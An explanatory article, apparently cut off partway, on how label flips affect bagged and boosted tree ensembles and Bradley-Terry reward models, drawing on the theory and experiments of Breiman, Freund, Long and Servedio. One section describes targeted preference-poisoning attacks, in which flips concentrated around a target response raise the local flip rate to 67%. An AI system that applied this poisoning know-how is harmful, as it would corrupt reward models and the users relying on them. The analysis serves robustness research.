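# Do bagging and boosting protect reward models from flipped preference labels?

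## How tree ensembles and reward models learn from labels

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples, such as patient records marked diabetic or healthy, or images marked with the letter they show. In any large collection some of the labels are wrong, and researchers have studied the effects of these errors for decades. Some of this research concerns ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models into a single prediction. Studies have repeatedly found that ensembles of decision trees built by a method called bagging tolerate a fair amount of random labelling error, as do some ensembles built by another method, boosting.

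Reward models can also be trained on wrong labels. A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's response, and developers use the scores to steer what the language model writes in future. The labels come from raters, who read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A rater may pick the worse one through carelessness or malice, and the data then records it as the preferred response. This error is called a label flip. If combining trees can correct for flipped labels, combining reward models might too, depending on how similarly the two kinds of model learn from labels.

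### Decision trees and their ensembles

A decision tree sorts examples by a sequence of yes-or-no tests on their features, such as whether a patient's blood glucose exceeds some threshold, until each example reaches an end point called a leaf. The training algorithm picks the tests that best separate the labels in the training data, and each leaf predicts the majority label among its training examples. Using the majority gives some protection against flipped labels. In a leaf with nine healthy patients, for example, the prediction changes only if at least five labels are flipped. Smaller leaves give less protection. Practitioners often grow trees until all the training examples in each leaf share a label, and then an example with a flipped label can end up alone in a leaf, so the tree repeats the error for every new case that lands there.

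Trees grown this deep are also unstable, so a small change in the data can produce quite a different tree. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) uses this instability. Bagging draws N examples at random with replacement from the N training examples, trains a tree on them, and repeats this some dozens of times. The trees then vote, or their outputs are averaged if they are numbers. Some examples appear several times in a draw and others not at all. The chance that a given example appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1 − 1/e as N grows, so each draw contains about 63% of the distinct examples. On a simulated three-class problem where the lowest possible error is 14%, a single tree misclassified 29.1% of test cases and 50 bagged trees misclassified 19.3%. Ten trees achieved most of that improvement.

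Breiman gives an example of how voting helps. Suppose that at some input the correct class is class 1 with probability 0.9, and that trees trained on fresh data predict class 1 only 60% of the time. A single tree is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The majority of a large number of trees almost always predicts class 1, so it is right with probability about 0.9. But if the trees are more likely to predict the wrong class, the majority almost always predicts the wrong class.

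Each flipped label appears in about 63% of the bootstrap samples, so bagging does not work against flips by keeping them away from most of the ensemble's members. Breiman also bagged nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training example, and on all six data sets the error rates were identical to those of a single classifier, to the decimal place given. The closest example is nearly always in more than half of the samples, so its label wins the vote even if it has been flipped. Any protection that bagged trees have must therefore come from something else, presumably that trees trained on different samples draw their boundaries in different places. A new case then shares a leaf with the flipped example in some trees and with correctly labelled neighbours in others. This requires correctly labelled neighbours, which usually exist when flips are random but may not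 when an attacker chooses them.

Random forests make the trees less correlated than bagging does. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defined the version now in common use, in which each tree gets a bootstrap sample, as in bagging, and each split is chosen from only a small random subset of the features. The paper bounds the forest's error by ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s is the strength of the trees (the average lead of the correct class over its closest rival in the vote) and ρ is the average correlation between them. With s = 0.6, lowering the correlation from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the bound from 0.71 to 0.18. Breiman thought the bound was probably loose, and these figures should not be read as predictions, but they illustrate why voting helps little when ensemble members make the same mistakes.

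Boosting trains its members in sequence. In AdaBoost, the best-known early version, all examples start with equal weight, and after each round the algorithm raises the weight of those the latest member got wrong. The final prediction is a weighted vote in which more accurate members count for more. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, describe the weight as concentrating on the "hard" examples. A flipped label makes an example very hard to fit because similar examples contradict it, so one member after another will get it wrong and its weight will keep rising. Freund and Schapire list susceptibility to noise as a weakness of the method. Later forms of boosting fit each new tree to the error that remains after the previous ones, and how much a wrong label distorts them depends on how steeply the loss function penalizes large errors.

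### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label for which of them a rater preferred. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number, the score. To connect scores with comparisons they assume the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

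P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For a labelled pair, the reward margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. The loss on the pair is −log σ(reward margin), and training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs. Because the loss depends only on the margin, adding 10 to every score changes nothing. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), this is still the standard method, though a carefully prompted language model now often supplies labels alongside human raters or in their place.

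Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. If the rater preferred A, the reward margin is 1.5, the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label is σ(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. If someone has flipped the label, the margin becomes −1.5 and the loss rises to 1.70. The last column below gives the slope of the loss, which is how strongly training on this pair pushes the two scores apart in the direction of its label. It equals one minus the probability in the third column.

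| Recorded label | Reward margin | Probability of that label | Loss | Push on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred (correct) | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| B preferred (flipped) | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

So the flipped label pushes about four and a half times as hard as the correct one. As in boosting, the examples that contradict the model get the most influence. But the push from a single pair can never exceed 1, while AdaBoost repeatedly multiplies the weight of an example that it keeps misclassifying. Lambert notes that most developers train on the preference data only once, to avoid overfitting. That gives a reward model less opportunity to memorise an individual flipped label than a deep tree has.

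Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In best-of-n selection, the unchanged language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

Reward modelling from human preferences used bagging from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained an ensemble of reward models on the answers. Each model was trained on a sample drawn with replacement, the same size as the full data set, and the final score was the average of the models' normalised scores. They kept the ensemble because it had helped in early experiments.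 They also used disagreement among the models to choose which clips to show next, which made the results worse on some tasks.

They also changed the loss, which bears more directly on flips. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people have a constant chance of error that does not vanish even when one clip is far better. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so the assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%, and the probability of the recorded label becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(margin). For a flipped pair with a margin of −5, the ordinary loss is 5.0 and the push on the margin is 0.99. The modified loss reduces these to 2.9 and 0.11, so a label that strongly contradicts the model's scores has less influence on training. A single model gets the same benefit from such a loss, so if an ensemble trained this way holds up under flips, the reason may be the loss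 rather than the ensemble.

### How far the comparison with classification holds

A preference pair is a labeled example for a two-class classifier. The input is a pair of responses, the label is whether the first is better, and the Bradley-Terry loss is the classifier's ordinary loss. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) makes this link explicit. If each response is represented by an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes its text, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, the Bradley-Terry model is exactly logistic regression on the difference between the two embeddings. A flipped preference is then a flipped class label, so theorems and experiments on label noise in classification could apply to reward models.

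Sun and colleagues go further and drop the pairing. They label each response as a winner or a loser, train an off-the-shelf classifier to predict that label, and use its confidence as the score. This means a tree ensemble can be used directly as a reward model. They tried several classifiers, including LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees.

Other features of reward modelling fit the comparison less well. A reward model outputs a score, and ensembles of reward models usually average their members' scores, so one wildly inflated score can outweigh all the others. In a majority vote among classifiers, a member that has gone badly wrong still has only one vote. Averaging also needs a common scale, which the loss does not supply, so Christiano and colleagues normalise the scores first. How exact the scores must be depends on their use. Sun and colleagues point out that best-of-n selection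 needs only the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same winner. Flips that compress all the scores without reordering them would therefore do no harm there. They could matter in reinforcement learning, which typically maximises an average score and so depends on the sizes of the differences.

Probably the most serious difference is that another process optimises against the scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that reward models are trained to predict comparisons but are not then used for that. Suppose a reward model is accurate except on one bad type of response, which makes up 1% of what the language model writes and which it scores above everything else. It would still be an excellent classifier, but best-of-16 selection would return a bad response for 15% of prompts (1 − 0.99^16). With n = 500, the setting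 Sun and colleagues used, the figure is 99%. An error too rare to noticeably affect test accuracy can therefore determine which response is selected. The literature on trees usually measures average error under flipped labels, which reveals little about such rare errors.

In the public contests where people compare chatbots, Sun and colleagues count 130 models and over 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average, and a few wrong votes have little effect. In reward modelling data, each response typically appears in only one comparison. There are no other labels on the same pair to offset a flipped one, so any correction has to come from similar pairs. Most tabular data used with trees also has one label per row, so this is a difference of degree. But Breiman's diabetes data described each of 768 patients with only eight numbers, and patients described so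 briefly have near neighbours. Whether two long texts about different questions count as neighbours depends on the embedding.

Finally, nobody can look up the correct label, because preferences, unlike a diabetes diagnosis, are partly a matter of taste. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, argue that even manual screening cannot reliably find tampered labels, since a strange label may be an honest opinion. Lambert adds that the chosen response is often only the better of the two, and both may be incorrect. But researchers need correct labels to start from if they want to measure the harm from flips. Sun and colleagues, like many others, therefore used an existing reward model as the rater and treated its scores as the truth. This method gives clean measurements, but only for the kinds of error that the experimenter chose to put in.

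### Four sources of wrong labels

The type of label error matters because labels can be wrong in at least four ways, and an ensemble may handle them differently.

The simplest kind of label error is random error. A rater loses attention or presses the wrong button, regardless of what the responses say. In the idealised form, called random flips, every label has the same probability of being reversed. Most theorems about label noise start from this case or one close to it.

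Errors can also concentrate on close calls. Sun and colleagues assume that a rater's chance of choosing correctly rises from one half towards certainty as the true difference between the responses grows. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case. With a true difference of 0.2, it implies a wrong choice 45% of the time; with a difference of 3, about 5%; with a difference of 6, about one time in 400. Errors of this type are comparatively benign. The loss already allows for them, and confusing two nearly equal responses costs little. In their simulations Sun and colleagues varied how sharply the simulated rater distinguished good from bad, which produced error rates from 5% to 38%. An experiment of that kind is a milder test than random flips at the same rate, which reverse obvious cases as often as subtle ones. (Graded answers would help to tell the two apart, but as Lambert reports, developers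 commonly reduce even an eight-point scale of preference to a single yes or no before training.)

A third source is the systematic bias of a group of raters. Lambert notes that raters favour longer answers, particular formatting, and responses that flatter them or agree with what they already believe. Such raters can follow their own standards carefully and still produce labels that are errors by another standard, such as accuracy. Collecting more labels from the same people repeats the bias, and every member of an ensemble trained on those labels will learn it. By Breiman's arithmetic, a vote among such members would, if anything, make the predictions worse.

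The last source of flipped labels is deliberate attack. Wu and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot alter the prompts or responses but can flip a limited number of labels to raise or lower the scores of particular target responses. The attacker might open fake rater accounts, infect users' devices with malware, or pay hired raters. Such flips are targeted flips, and the limit on their number is the attacker's flip budget. A budget that is a small share of the whole data set can still be enough to flip most of the labels that bear on the target. Suppose a data set has 100,000 preference pairs, and 300 of them bear on the target, such as responses that recommend a certain drug. An attacker who flips 200 of those 300 labels changes 0.2% of the data, but the local flip rate, the share of flipped labels among the pairs that bear on the target, is 67%. Flipping 0.2% of all labels at random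 would change, on average, less than one of the 300. At a local rate of 67%, the correctly labelled neighbours that bagged trees seem to rely on are in the minority.

The question about bagging and boosting is therefore which of these errors each kind of ensemble limits, and by how much. The answer probably depends in large part on how many members train on a given flipped label. In bagging, about 63% of them do. In the usual form of boosting, the label stays in the training data for the whole sequence. A seed ensemble consists of several models trained on the same data that differ only in their random starting point or in the order of the examples, so every member trains on the flipped label. A partitioned ensemble divides the data into separate parts and trains one model on each, so only one member trains on the flipped label, but each member learns from only a fraction of the comparisons.

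## What is proved about random flips in trees, boosting and preference pairs

Random flips, which reverse each label with the same probability e, are the easiest label errors to analyse. The theory assumes e is below 50%, since at 50% the labels carry no information. Most of the positive results also assume unlimited data, an assumption that matters more for reward models than for trees.

### Why a large leaf outvotes random flips

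Take a leaf that holds 100 patients, 80 of them healthy and 20 diabetic. If 30% of the labels flip at random, about 24 of the healthy patients now count as diabetic and about 6 of the diabetic ones count as healthy. That leaves 62 labels for healthy and 38 for diabetic. The majority has shrunk, but the leaf still predicts the right class. In general a true share p becomes

p′ = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so p′ lies on the same side of ½ as p. With e = 0.3, flips shrink the gap between p and ½ to 40% of its size.

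Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016) proved in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* that the same arithmetic protects the structure of the tree. Many tree algorithms choose each test by how much it reduces the Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group with share p of one class. Random flips at rate e multiply this reduction by (1 − 2e)² for every candidate test. At a flip rate of 30%, every reduction shrinks to 16% of its original size, so the best test stays the best. With unlimited data, the algorithm therefore builds the same tree from flipped labels as from correct ones, and every leaf keeps its label. The result also holds for two other common criteria, the misclassification rate and the "twoing" rule.

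With entropy, another popular measure of impurity, random flips can change which test is chosen. In a counterexample from Ghosh and colleagues, one test splits the data into halves in which 10% and 50% of the examples are positive. A second test separates out 30% of the data, in which only 1% of the examples are positive. Without flips, the second test scores better because entropy gives nearly pure groups a large advantage. At a flip rate of 40%, 40.2% of that group looks positive, so the advantage disappears and the first test scores better. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that such cases are unusual, since in many simulations the same test scored best on entropy with and without flips.

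Real leaves hold a limited number of examples, so random flips can make at least half the labels in a leaf wrong. The table gives the chance of this for a leaf whose examples all truly belong to one class.

| Examples in the leaf | 10% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 22% | 35% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 10% | 27% |
| 25 | under 0.0001% | 1.7% | 15% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.002% | 2.7% |

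Fully grown trees, whose leaves are small, therefore get little protection from the majority. Ghosh and colleagues also give a general bound. The majority survives with probability at least 1 − δ if the leaf holds at least

2 ln(1/δ) / (d²(1 − 2e)²)

examples, where d is the lead of the majority class as a share of the leaf. For a pure leaf, 30% flips and a 1% risk of failure, this comes to 58 examples. The bound is loose (31 are enough), but the factor 1/(1 − 2e)² is informative, because it gives the price of flips in data. That price is 6.25 at a flip rate of 30% and 25 at a rate of 40%. In a simulation on a checkerboard pattern, a tree reached 95% accuracy from 400 examples with 20% flips and needed 4,000 with 40%, close to the ninefold increase that the formula implies. On the same pattern, trees with small leaves were not robust even when the training set held 20,000 examples, while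 a minimum of 50 examples per leaf seemed to be enough for 30% flips.

In a pure leaf, the flip rate can vary between examples. If every example has a flip probability below one half, the majority label stays the same in a large enough leaf. An attacker who flips most of the labels around one target violates this condition.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a vote among the trees in a forest is robust to random label flips if every tree is. This is true, but it covers only forests whose trees have large leaves. Forests of fully grown trees must be robust for another reason, and Ghosh and colleagues point to the lower variance that comes from averaging trees.

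Suppose B members each make a prediction with variance s² (a different quantity from the strength s in Breiman's bound), and any two of them have correlation ρ. Adding up the B variances and the B(B − 1) covariances and dividing by B² gives the variance of their average:

ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/B.

Adding members shrinks only the second term. With s² = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.37 with ten members and 0.307 with a hundred, and it never falls below 0.3. With ρ = 0.9, a hundred members reduce the variance to only 0.901, slightly below the single-member variance of 1.

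For label flips, the relevant variance is how much a prediction would change if a different random set of labels had been flipped. Members that train on the same flipped labels tend to make the same mistakes, which raises ρ. Bagging lowers ρ somewhat because two bagged trees both train on a given example only about 40% of the time (0.63²), and their decision boundaries also differ. In a seed ensemble, only the random initialization or the order of the data can lower ρ.

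The formula leaves out any error that all members share on average. Each member's prediction is the truth plus a common error c plus an error of its own. Averaging cancels much of the individual error but leaves c unchanged, whatever the value of B. Random flips produce a common error. If the true share at some point is 0.80 and the flip rate is 30%, a thousand members that each learned the recorded share exactly would all predict 0.62, and so would their average. This doesn't harm a classifier that only has to predict which side of one half the answer is on, but it does harm a reward model, which is also supposed to output the size of the preference.

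### Why AdaBoost concentrates on flipped labels

AdaBoost's difficulty with flipped labels begins with how it weights training examples. A member's weighted error ε is the total weight of the examples it misclassifies, where all the weights sum to 1. The member gets a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε). AdaBoost then multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by exp(α) and of every other example by exp(−α), and rescales the weights to sum to 1 again.

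With ε = 0.2 the vote is ½ ln 4 = 0.69, and the two factors are 2 and ½. Before rescaling, the weights sum to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × ½ = 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 makes the final factors 2.5 for misclassified examples and 0.625 for the others. An example that three such members in a row get wrong ends up with 2.5³ = 15.6 times its original weight. One that all three get right falls to about a quarter of its original weight, so the first example now counts 64 times as much as the second.

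The general factor for a misclassified example is 1/(2ε), so misclassified examples always hold exactly half the total weight after the update. Suppose 20% of the labels are flipped and the first member predicts every true label correctly. Its measured error is 0.2, all from flipped labels, and those examples hold half the weight in the next round. The second member then gains as much from fitting the flipped labels as from fitting the correct ones. A lower flip rate makes each flipped example's weight grow by a larger factor. At 5% flips, the update after a perfect first member multiplies those weights by ten.

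Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, compares AdaBoost's weights with those of LogitBoost, a variant that researchers have regarded as more tolerant of noise. Both algorithms can be seen as minimising a potential, a loss that depends on an example's margin m (the ensemble's score, counted as positive if it agrees with the label). AdaBoost's potential is exp(−m), which is also the weight it gives the example. LogitBoost's potential is ln(1 + exp(−m)), and its weight is 1/(1 + exp(m)), which never exceeds 1. At a margin of −5, AdaBoost's weight is 148 and LogitBoost's is 0.99.

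LogitBoost is the better comparison for reward models. Training a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), so the Bradley-Terry loss is exactly LogitBoost's potential with the reward margin as m. Any problem that random flips cause with that potential could therefore also occur in a reward model.

### The theorem against convex boosters

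Random flips can make boosting fail even when the weights are bounded. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, Long and Servedio (2008) studied boosters that minimise a convex potential, which is a smooth convex function of the margin that never increases, slopes downward at zero and approaches zero as the margin grows. They proved that for any such potential and any flip rate between 0 and 50%, there is a data set that the booster learns perfectly from correct labels, but on which it does no better than a coin toss after random flips. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates the theorem and notes that it covers the potentials of AdaBoost and LogitBoost.

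The data set has four examples, all truly positive, each with two coordinates. The booster scores an example by a weighted sum of the coordinates. A positive weight on the first coordinate and zero on the second classifies all four correctly. Long and Servedio let one small distance in the data set depend on the potential and the flip rate. For LogitBoost's potential and 10% flips, a distance of 0.02 works, and the potential then reaches its minimum at weights of about 2.45 and 9.27.

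| Example | Copies | Coordinates | Score at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | (1, 0) | 2.45 |
| "Puller" | 1 | (0.02, 0.10) | 0.98 |
| "Penalizer" | 2 | (0.02, −0.02) | −0.14 |

Both penalizers have negative scores, so the booster gets half the examples wrong. With the first coordinate alone, a weight of 100 would give each penalizer a comfortably positive score of 2. But the large-margin example has a flipped label 10% of the time, and with that weight its margin would then be −100 and its loss about 100. The flipped label therefore keeps the first weight at around 2.5. The booster can still reduce its loss by raising the second weight, which improves the puller's score five times as fast as it worsens each penalizer's, and it raises that weight far enough to make the penalizers' scores negative. The resulting average loss is 0.56, compared with 0.59 for the best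 rule that uses only the first coordinate.

The usual remedies for overfitting do not help. In the journal version of the paper, Long and Servedio (2010) rotate the four points so that the bad solution lies along a single coordinate. The booster then reaches it in the first round, so early stopping cannot prevent it. Boosters that limit the total size of the weights to a bound fixed in advance fail on a different small data set. Three convex boosters also made many training errors on a larger data set of the same design as the four points, with 10% of the labels flipped.

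The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a bad data set exists for each potential and flip rate, but not how often real data resemble it. The result also depends on which base classifiers the booster may combine, and the reply addresses this dependence.

### The reply: the model class matters

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to linear separators, the kind of model in Long and Servedio's construction, rather than to convex losses or boosting. An earlier version, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), gives the argument in detail. Mansour and colleagues devised a convex booster that can build several kinds of model. When it builds a weighted sum of the coordinates, it fails on the four examples as Long and Servedio predict. When it builds a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour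 classifier on the same data, it reaches the best possible prediction at any flip rate below 50%. To prove this for trees, they apply the formula p′ = e + (1 − 2e)p at each leaf, as Ghosh and colleagues do.

The tree's success on these data is almost trivial. All four examples are positive, so a single leaf that predicts the majority label classifies them all correctly. The weighted sum of two coordinates has no constant term, so it cannot predict positive for every input.

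The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Long and Servedio had already pointed out that their theorem does not contradict proofs that boosting converges to the best classifier when its base classifiers are rich enough. A linear rule has to choose between many errors with small loss and a few with large loss. A sufficiently flexible rule can avoid this choice by being equally unconfident everywhere, which gives every error the same small loss. Boosted trees are much closer to the flexible case, so the theorem is weak evidence against them.

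However, the reply also depends on a strong assumption. Mansour and colleagues train on the whole domain, with several correctly labelled copies of each example for every flipped copy. The majority label at each point is correct by construction, so the flips don't harm even nearest-neighbour classification. With only one label per point, a nearest-neighbour classifier would repeat every flip. The reply therefore shows that flexible models avoid the failure described in the theorem when labels repeat, but it provides little evidence about data without repeated labels.

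This applies directly to reward models whose score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. Their reward margin is also a weighted sum, and it can't have a constant term because swapping the two responses must reverse its sign. Long and Servedio's four examples can therefore be read as four preference pairs, and a linear reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss under 10% random flips would rank two of them wrongly. Predicting "positive" everywhere would avoid these errors, but it would mean always preferring whichever response comes first.

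A neural network trained end to end is more flexible and could in principle give each of the four pairs its own margin of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, the correct value for a label that is right 90% of the time. To learn that value, it needs several labels on each pair or on pairs it treats alike. With only one label per pair, the same flexibility lets it fit the flipped label too.

### Boosters that give up on hopeless examples

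Freund's own remedy was to drop convexity. His Boost-by-Majority algorithm fixes the number of rounds in advance and gives every member one vote. Its potential, as written out in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014), is the probability that an example will end up misclassified if each remaining member gets it right with a fixed probability slightly above one half. An example's weight is how much the next vote can change that probability. If an example is twelve votes behind with ten rounds left, it will be misclassified however the remaining members vote, so its weight is zero, whereas AdaBoost would give it a very large weight.

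Fixing the number of rounds is impractical, and so is ignoring differences in accuracy between members. BrownBoost removes both restrictions by replacing the count of rounds with a continuous clock and letting better members have larger votes. RobustBoost is a refinement that aims for a chosen minimum margin on most examples. Its weight function is a bell curve over the margin,

w = exp(−(m − μ)² / (2σ²)),

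where μ and σ change as the clock runs from 0 to 1. With the setting that Freund recommends, σ falls from about 2.5 at the start to 0.1 at the end. Early on, examples with a wide range of margins count. By the end only those very close to the target margin do, and one that lies a full unit below it has a weight of exp(−50), which is effectively nothing.

The user of either algorithm has to set an error goal, which is roughly how many examples to abandon. Cheamanunkul and colleagues advise setting it slightly above the flip rate. If the goal is too low, the clock almost stops and the classifier is poor. With a goal of zero, BrownBoost becomes AdaBoost. The method also assumes that the hopeless examples are the mislabelled ones. This is usually right when flips are random, but where flipped labels form a local majority, the correctly labelled examples would look hopeless instead.

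Reward modelling has an equivalent that does not require boosting. The loss that Christiano and colleagues used allows for random answers, so once a pair's margin is strongly negative, its gradient shrinks as the margin gets worse. This loss is not convex, so Long and Servedio's theorem does not cover it.

### What random flips do to preference probabilities

For a preference pair, let p be the probability that a rater truly prefers response A to response B. Flipping each label at random with probability e changes p to e + (1 − 2e)p, as in a leaf. If 80% of raters prefer A and 30% of the labels flip, 62% of the labels still favor A.

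The Bradley-Terry model turns probabilities into score differences through the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Here the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.49. The table shows how the effect of a 30% flip rate varies with the strength of the preference.

| True preference for A | True score difference | Recorded preference | Difference implied by the record | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 54% | 0.16 | 40% |
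| 80% | 1.39 | 62% | 0.49 | 35% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 68% | 0.75 | 26% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 69.6% | 0.83 | 18% |

However much better A is, the recorded preference cannot exceed 70%, so the implied difference is at most ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. As a result, a catastrophic response and a fairly poor one look almost equally bad.

Another kind of noise would preserve the Bradley-Terry form. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes simulated raters noisier by dividing every score difference by a "temperature". Doubling the temperature halves all differences, so a pair that raters labelled correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. Random flips at a rate of 18.75% would have the same effect on that pair. But a pair with 99% agreement falls to 91% under the higher temperature and to 81% under the flips. Halving the true scores is enough to fit all the data after the temperature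 change, whereas no set of scores fits all the data after random flips, except by coincidence.

For example, suppose A beats B by 1.39 and B beats C by 1.39, so A beats C by 2.77. With 30% flips, the three recorded differences are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.74. Scores that fit the first two would put A ahead of C by 0.98 instead of 0.74, so training can fit all three only approximately.

Usually the compromise distorts only the sizes of the score gaps. If some pairs are never compared, it can also reverse the order of two responses, even with unlimited labels. Suppose five responses have true scores of 4.6 (A), 4.2 (B), 2.8 (D), 1.4 (E) and 0 (C), and raters compare only the pairs A–C, B–D, D–E and E–C. With 30% flips, the fitted gap between A and C shrinks from 4.6 to 0.83. The three gaps linking B to C shrink from 1.4 to 0.49 each, which together put B 1.48 above C. The fitted scores therefore rank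 B above A, although A is better. The recorded majority is correct for every pair that raters compared, and the error arises when the model combines the pairs into a single scale. In practice, reward models link responses through their embeddings and not through explicit chains, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

A different loss can avoid the problem. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study symmetric losses, whose values at margins m and −m always add up to the same constant. One is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(m)). With a symmetric loss, random flips multiply the difference in average loss between any two reward models by 1 − 2e, so the model that is best on the flipped labels is also best on the correct ones. The Bradley-Terry loss lacks this property. A symmetric loss recovers the order of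 the responses but not the size of the differences between them. The order would be enough for best-of-n selection.

Nishimori and colleagues also consider flips that affect one position more often than the other, for instance because a rater tends to click on the first response. If the order of presentation is random, these flips are equivalent to random flips at the average rate, because swapping the two responses reverses the label. For example, flip rates of 40% and 20% on equally common labels act like a single rate of 30%. Their proof does not cover flips that depend on the content of the responses, which they acknowledge as a gap.

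### Which steps of the tree proofs carry over

The formula for p′ does not depend on trees, so it holds unchanged for preference pairs. The result about the choice of splits also holds if the reward model is a tree ensemble. With the winner-or-loser labels that Sun and colleagues use, a flipped pair produces two wrong labels, one on each response. Each response's label still has probability e of being wrong, though, and the Gini gains shrink by the same factor as before. If both responses fall into the same leaf, the flip does no harm there, because the leaf receives one winner and one loser either way.

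The variance formula and its limit apply to any average, including averaged reward scores. Averaging more members does not undo the compression from 80% to 62%, because all members share it.

The majority vote is the step that needs many examples in each leaf. If raters prefer one kind of response to another 80% of the time, then by the bound of Ghosh and colleagues, a 99% chance that the recorded majority is right takes about 26 comparable pairs without flips and about 160 with 30% flips. It is less clear what makes 160 comparisons similar than what makes 160 patients similar. Sun and colleagues note that a data set with N responses typically contains N/2 comparisons, whereas estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons. With 100,000 responses, the data set would contain 50,000 comparisons, but estimating the scores would take more than a million, ignoring constants.

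Embeddings are supposed to bridge this gap by letting the model apply what it learned from one pair to similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model on fixed embeddings converges to the true scores, up to an added constant, as the number of pairs grows. But the proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, which random flips break, and the convergence rate it guarantees is very slow when embeddings are long. If the true reward function has a smoothness of 2, as the theorem defines it, and the embedding has 1,000 numbers, the main factor in the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−0.002) in the least favourable case. A million pairs would reduce it by less than 3%. Real reward models learn much faster than this, presumably because good embeddings have a far simpler structure than the worst case allows, which the theorem does not describe.

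A toy experiment by Nishimori and colleagues gives some idea of how far results on a finite sample can be from the limit. They trained a small network for a hundred passes over 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit having the higher reward. With the Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% without flips to 66.2% at a flip rate of 30%, even though flips at that rate don't change the order of any pair in expectation. With the sigmoid loss, accuracy at the same flip rate was 80.9%. The network had ample opportunity to memorise flipped labels in a hundred passes, whereas reward models are usually trained for only one.

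Label noise does less harm when there is much more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation with 300,000 comparisons in which noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. The results still followed the trend that the theory predicts, though slightly less closely. The theorem for noisy labels requires more comparisons to guarantee this trend than the theorem for clean labels does. However, the noise came from the Bradley-Terry model, so most of the wrong labels were on close calls, where errors do comparatively little harm.

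## Experiments that flip labels in bagged and boosted trees

Trees train quickly, so researchers can corrupt the labels of a dozen or more real data sets, grow hundreds of trees on each and measure how much accuracy the trees lose. Such experiments go back to the 1990s. At low flip rates, their results fit the theory in that bagged trees lose little accuracy, while AdaBoost loses its lead over them. At a flip rate of 30%, bagged trees lose a lot of accuracy too.

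### Bagging, forests and AdaBoost at flip rates up to 20%

Dietterich (2000) compared bagging, AdaBoost and randomisation in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*. Randomisation trains every tree on the full data but picks each split at random from the 20 best. On 33 data sets without added noise, AdaBoost was significantly better than bagging on eight and worse on one. Dietterich then changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in nine of the data sets to a wrong class. Each cell in the table below gives the number of data sets on which the first method won, lost and tied.

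| Flip rate | Bagging against AdaBoost | Bagging against a single tree | AdaBoost against a single tree | Randomisation against bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–5–4 | 4–0–5 | 6–0–3 | 3–3–3 |
| 5% | 5–1–3 | 6–0–3 | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 |
| 10% | 6–1–2 | 5–0–4 | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 |
| 20% | 6–0–3 | 7–0–2 | 3–6–0 | 0–2–7 |

Flipping 5% of the labels was enough to reverse the ranking of bagging and AdaBoost. At 20%, AdaBoost did worse than a single tree on six of the nine data sets.

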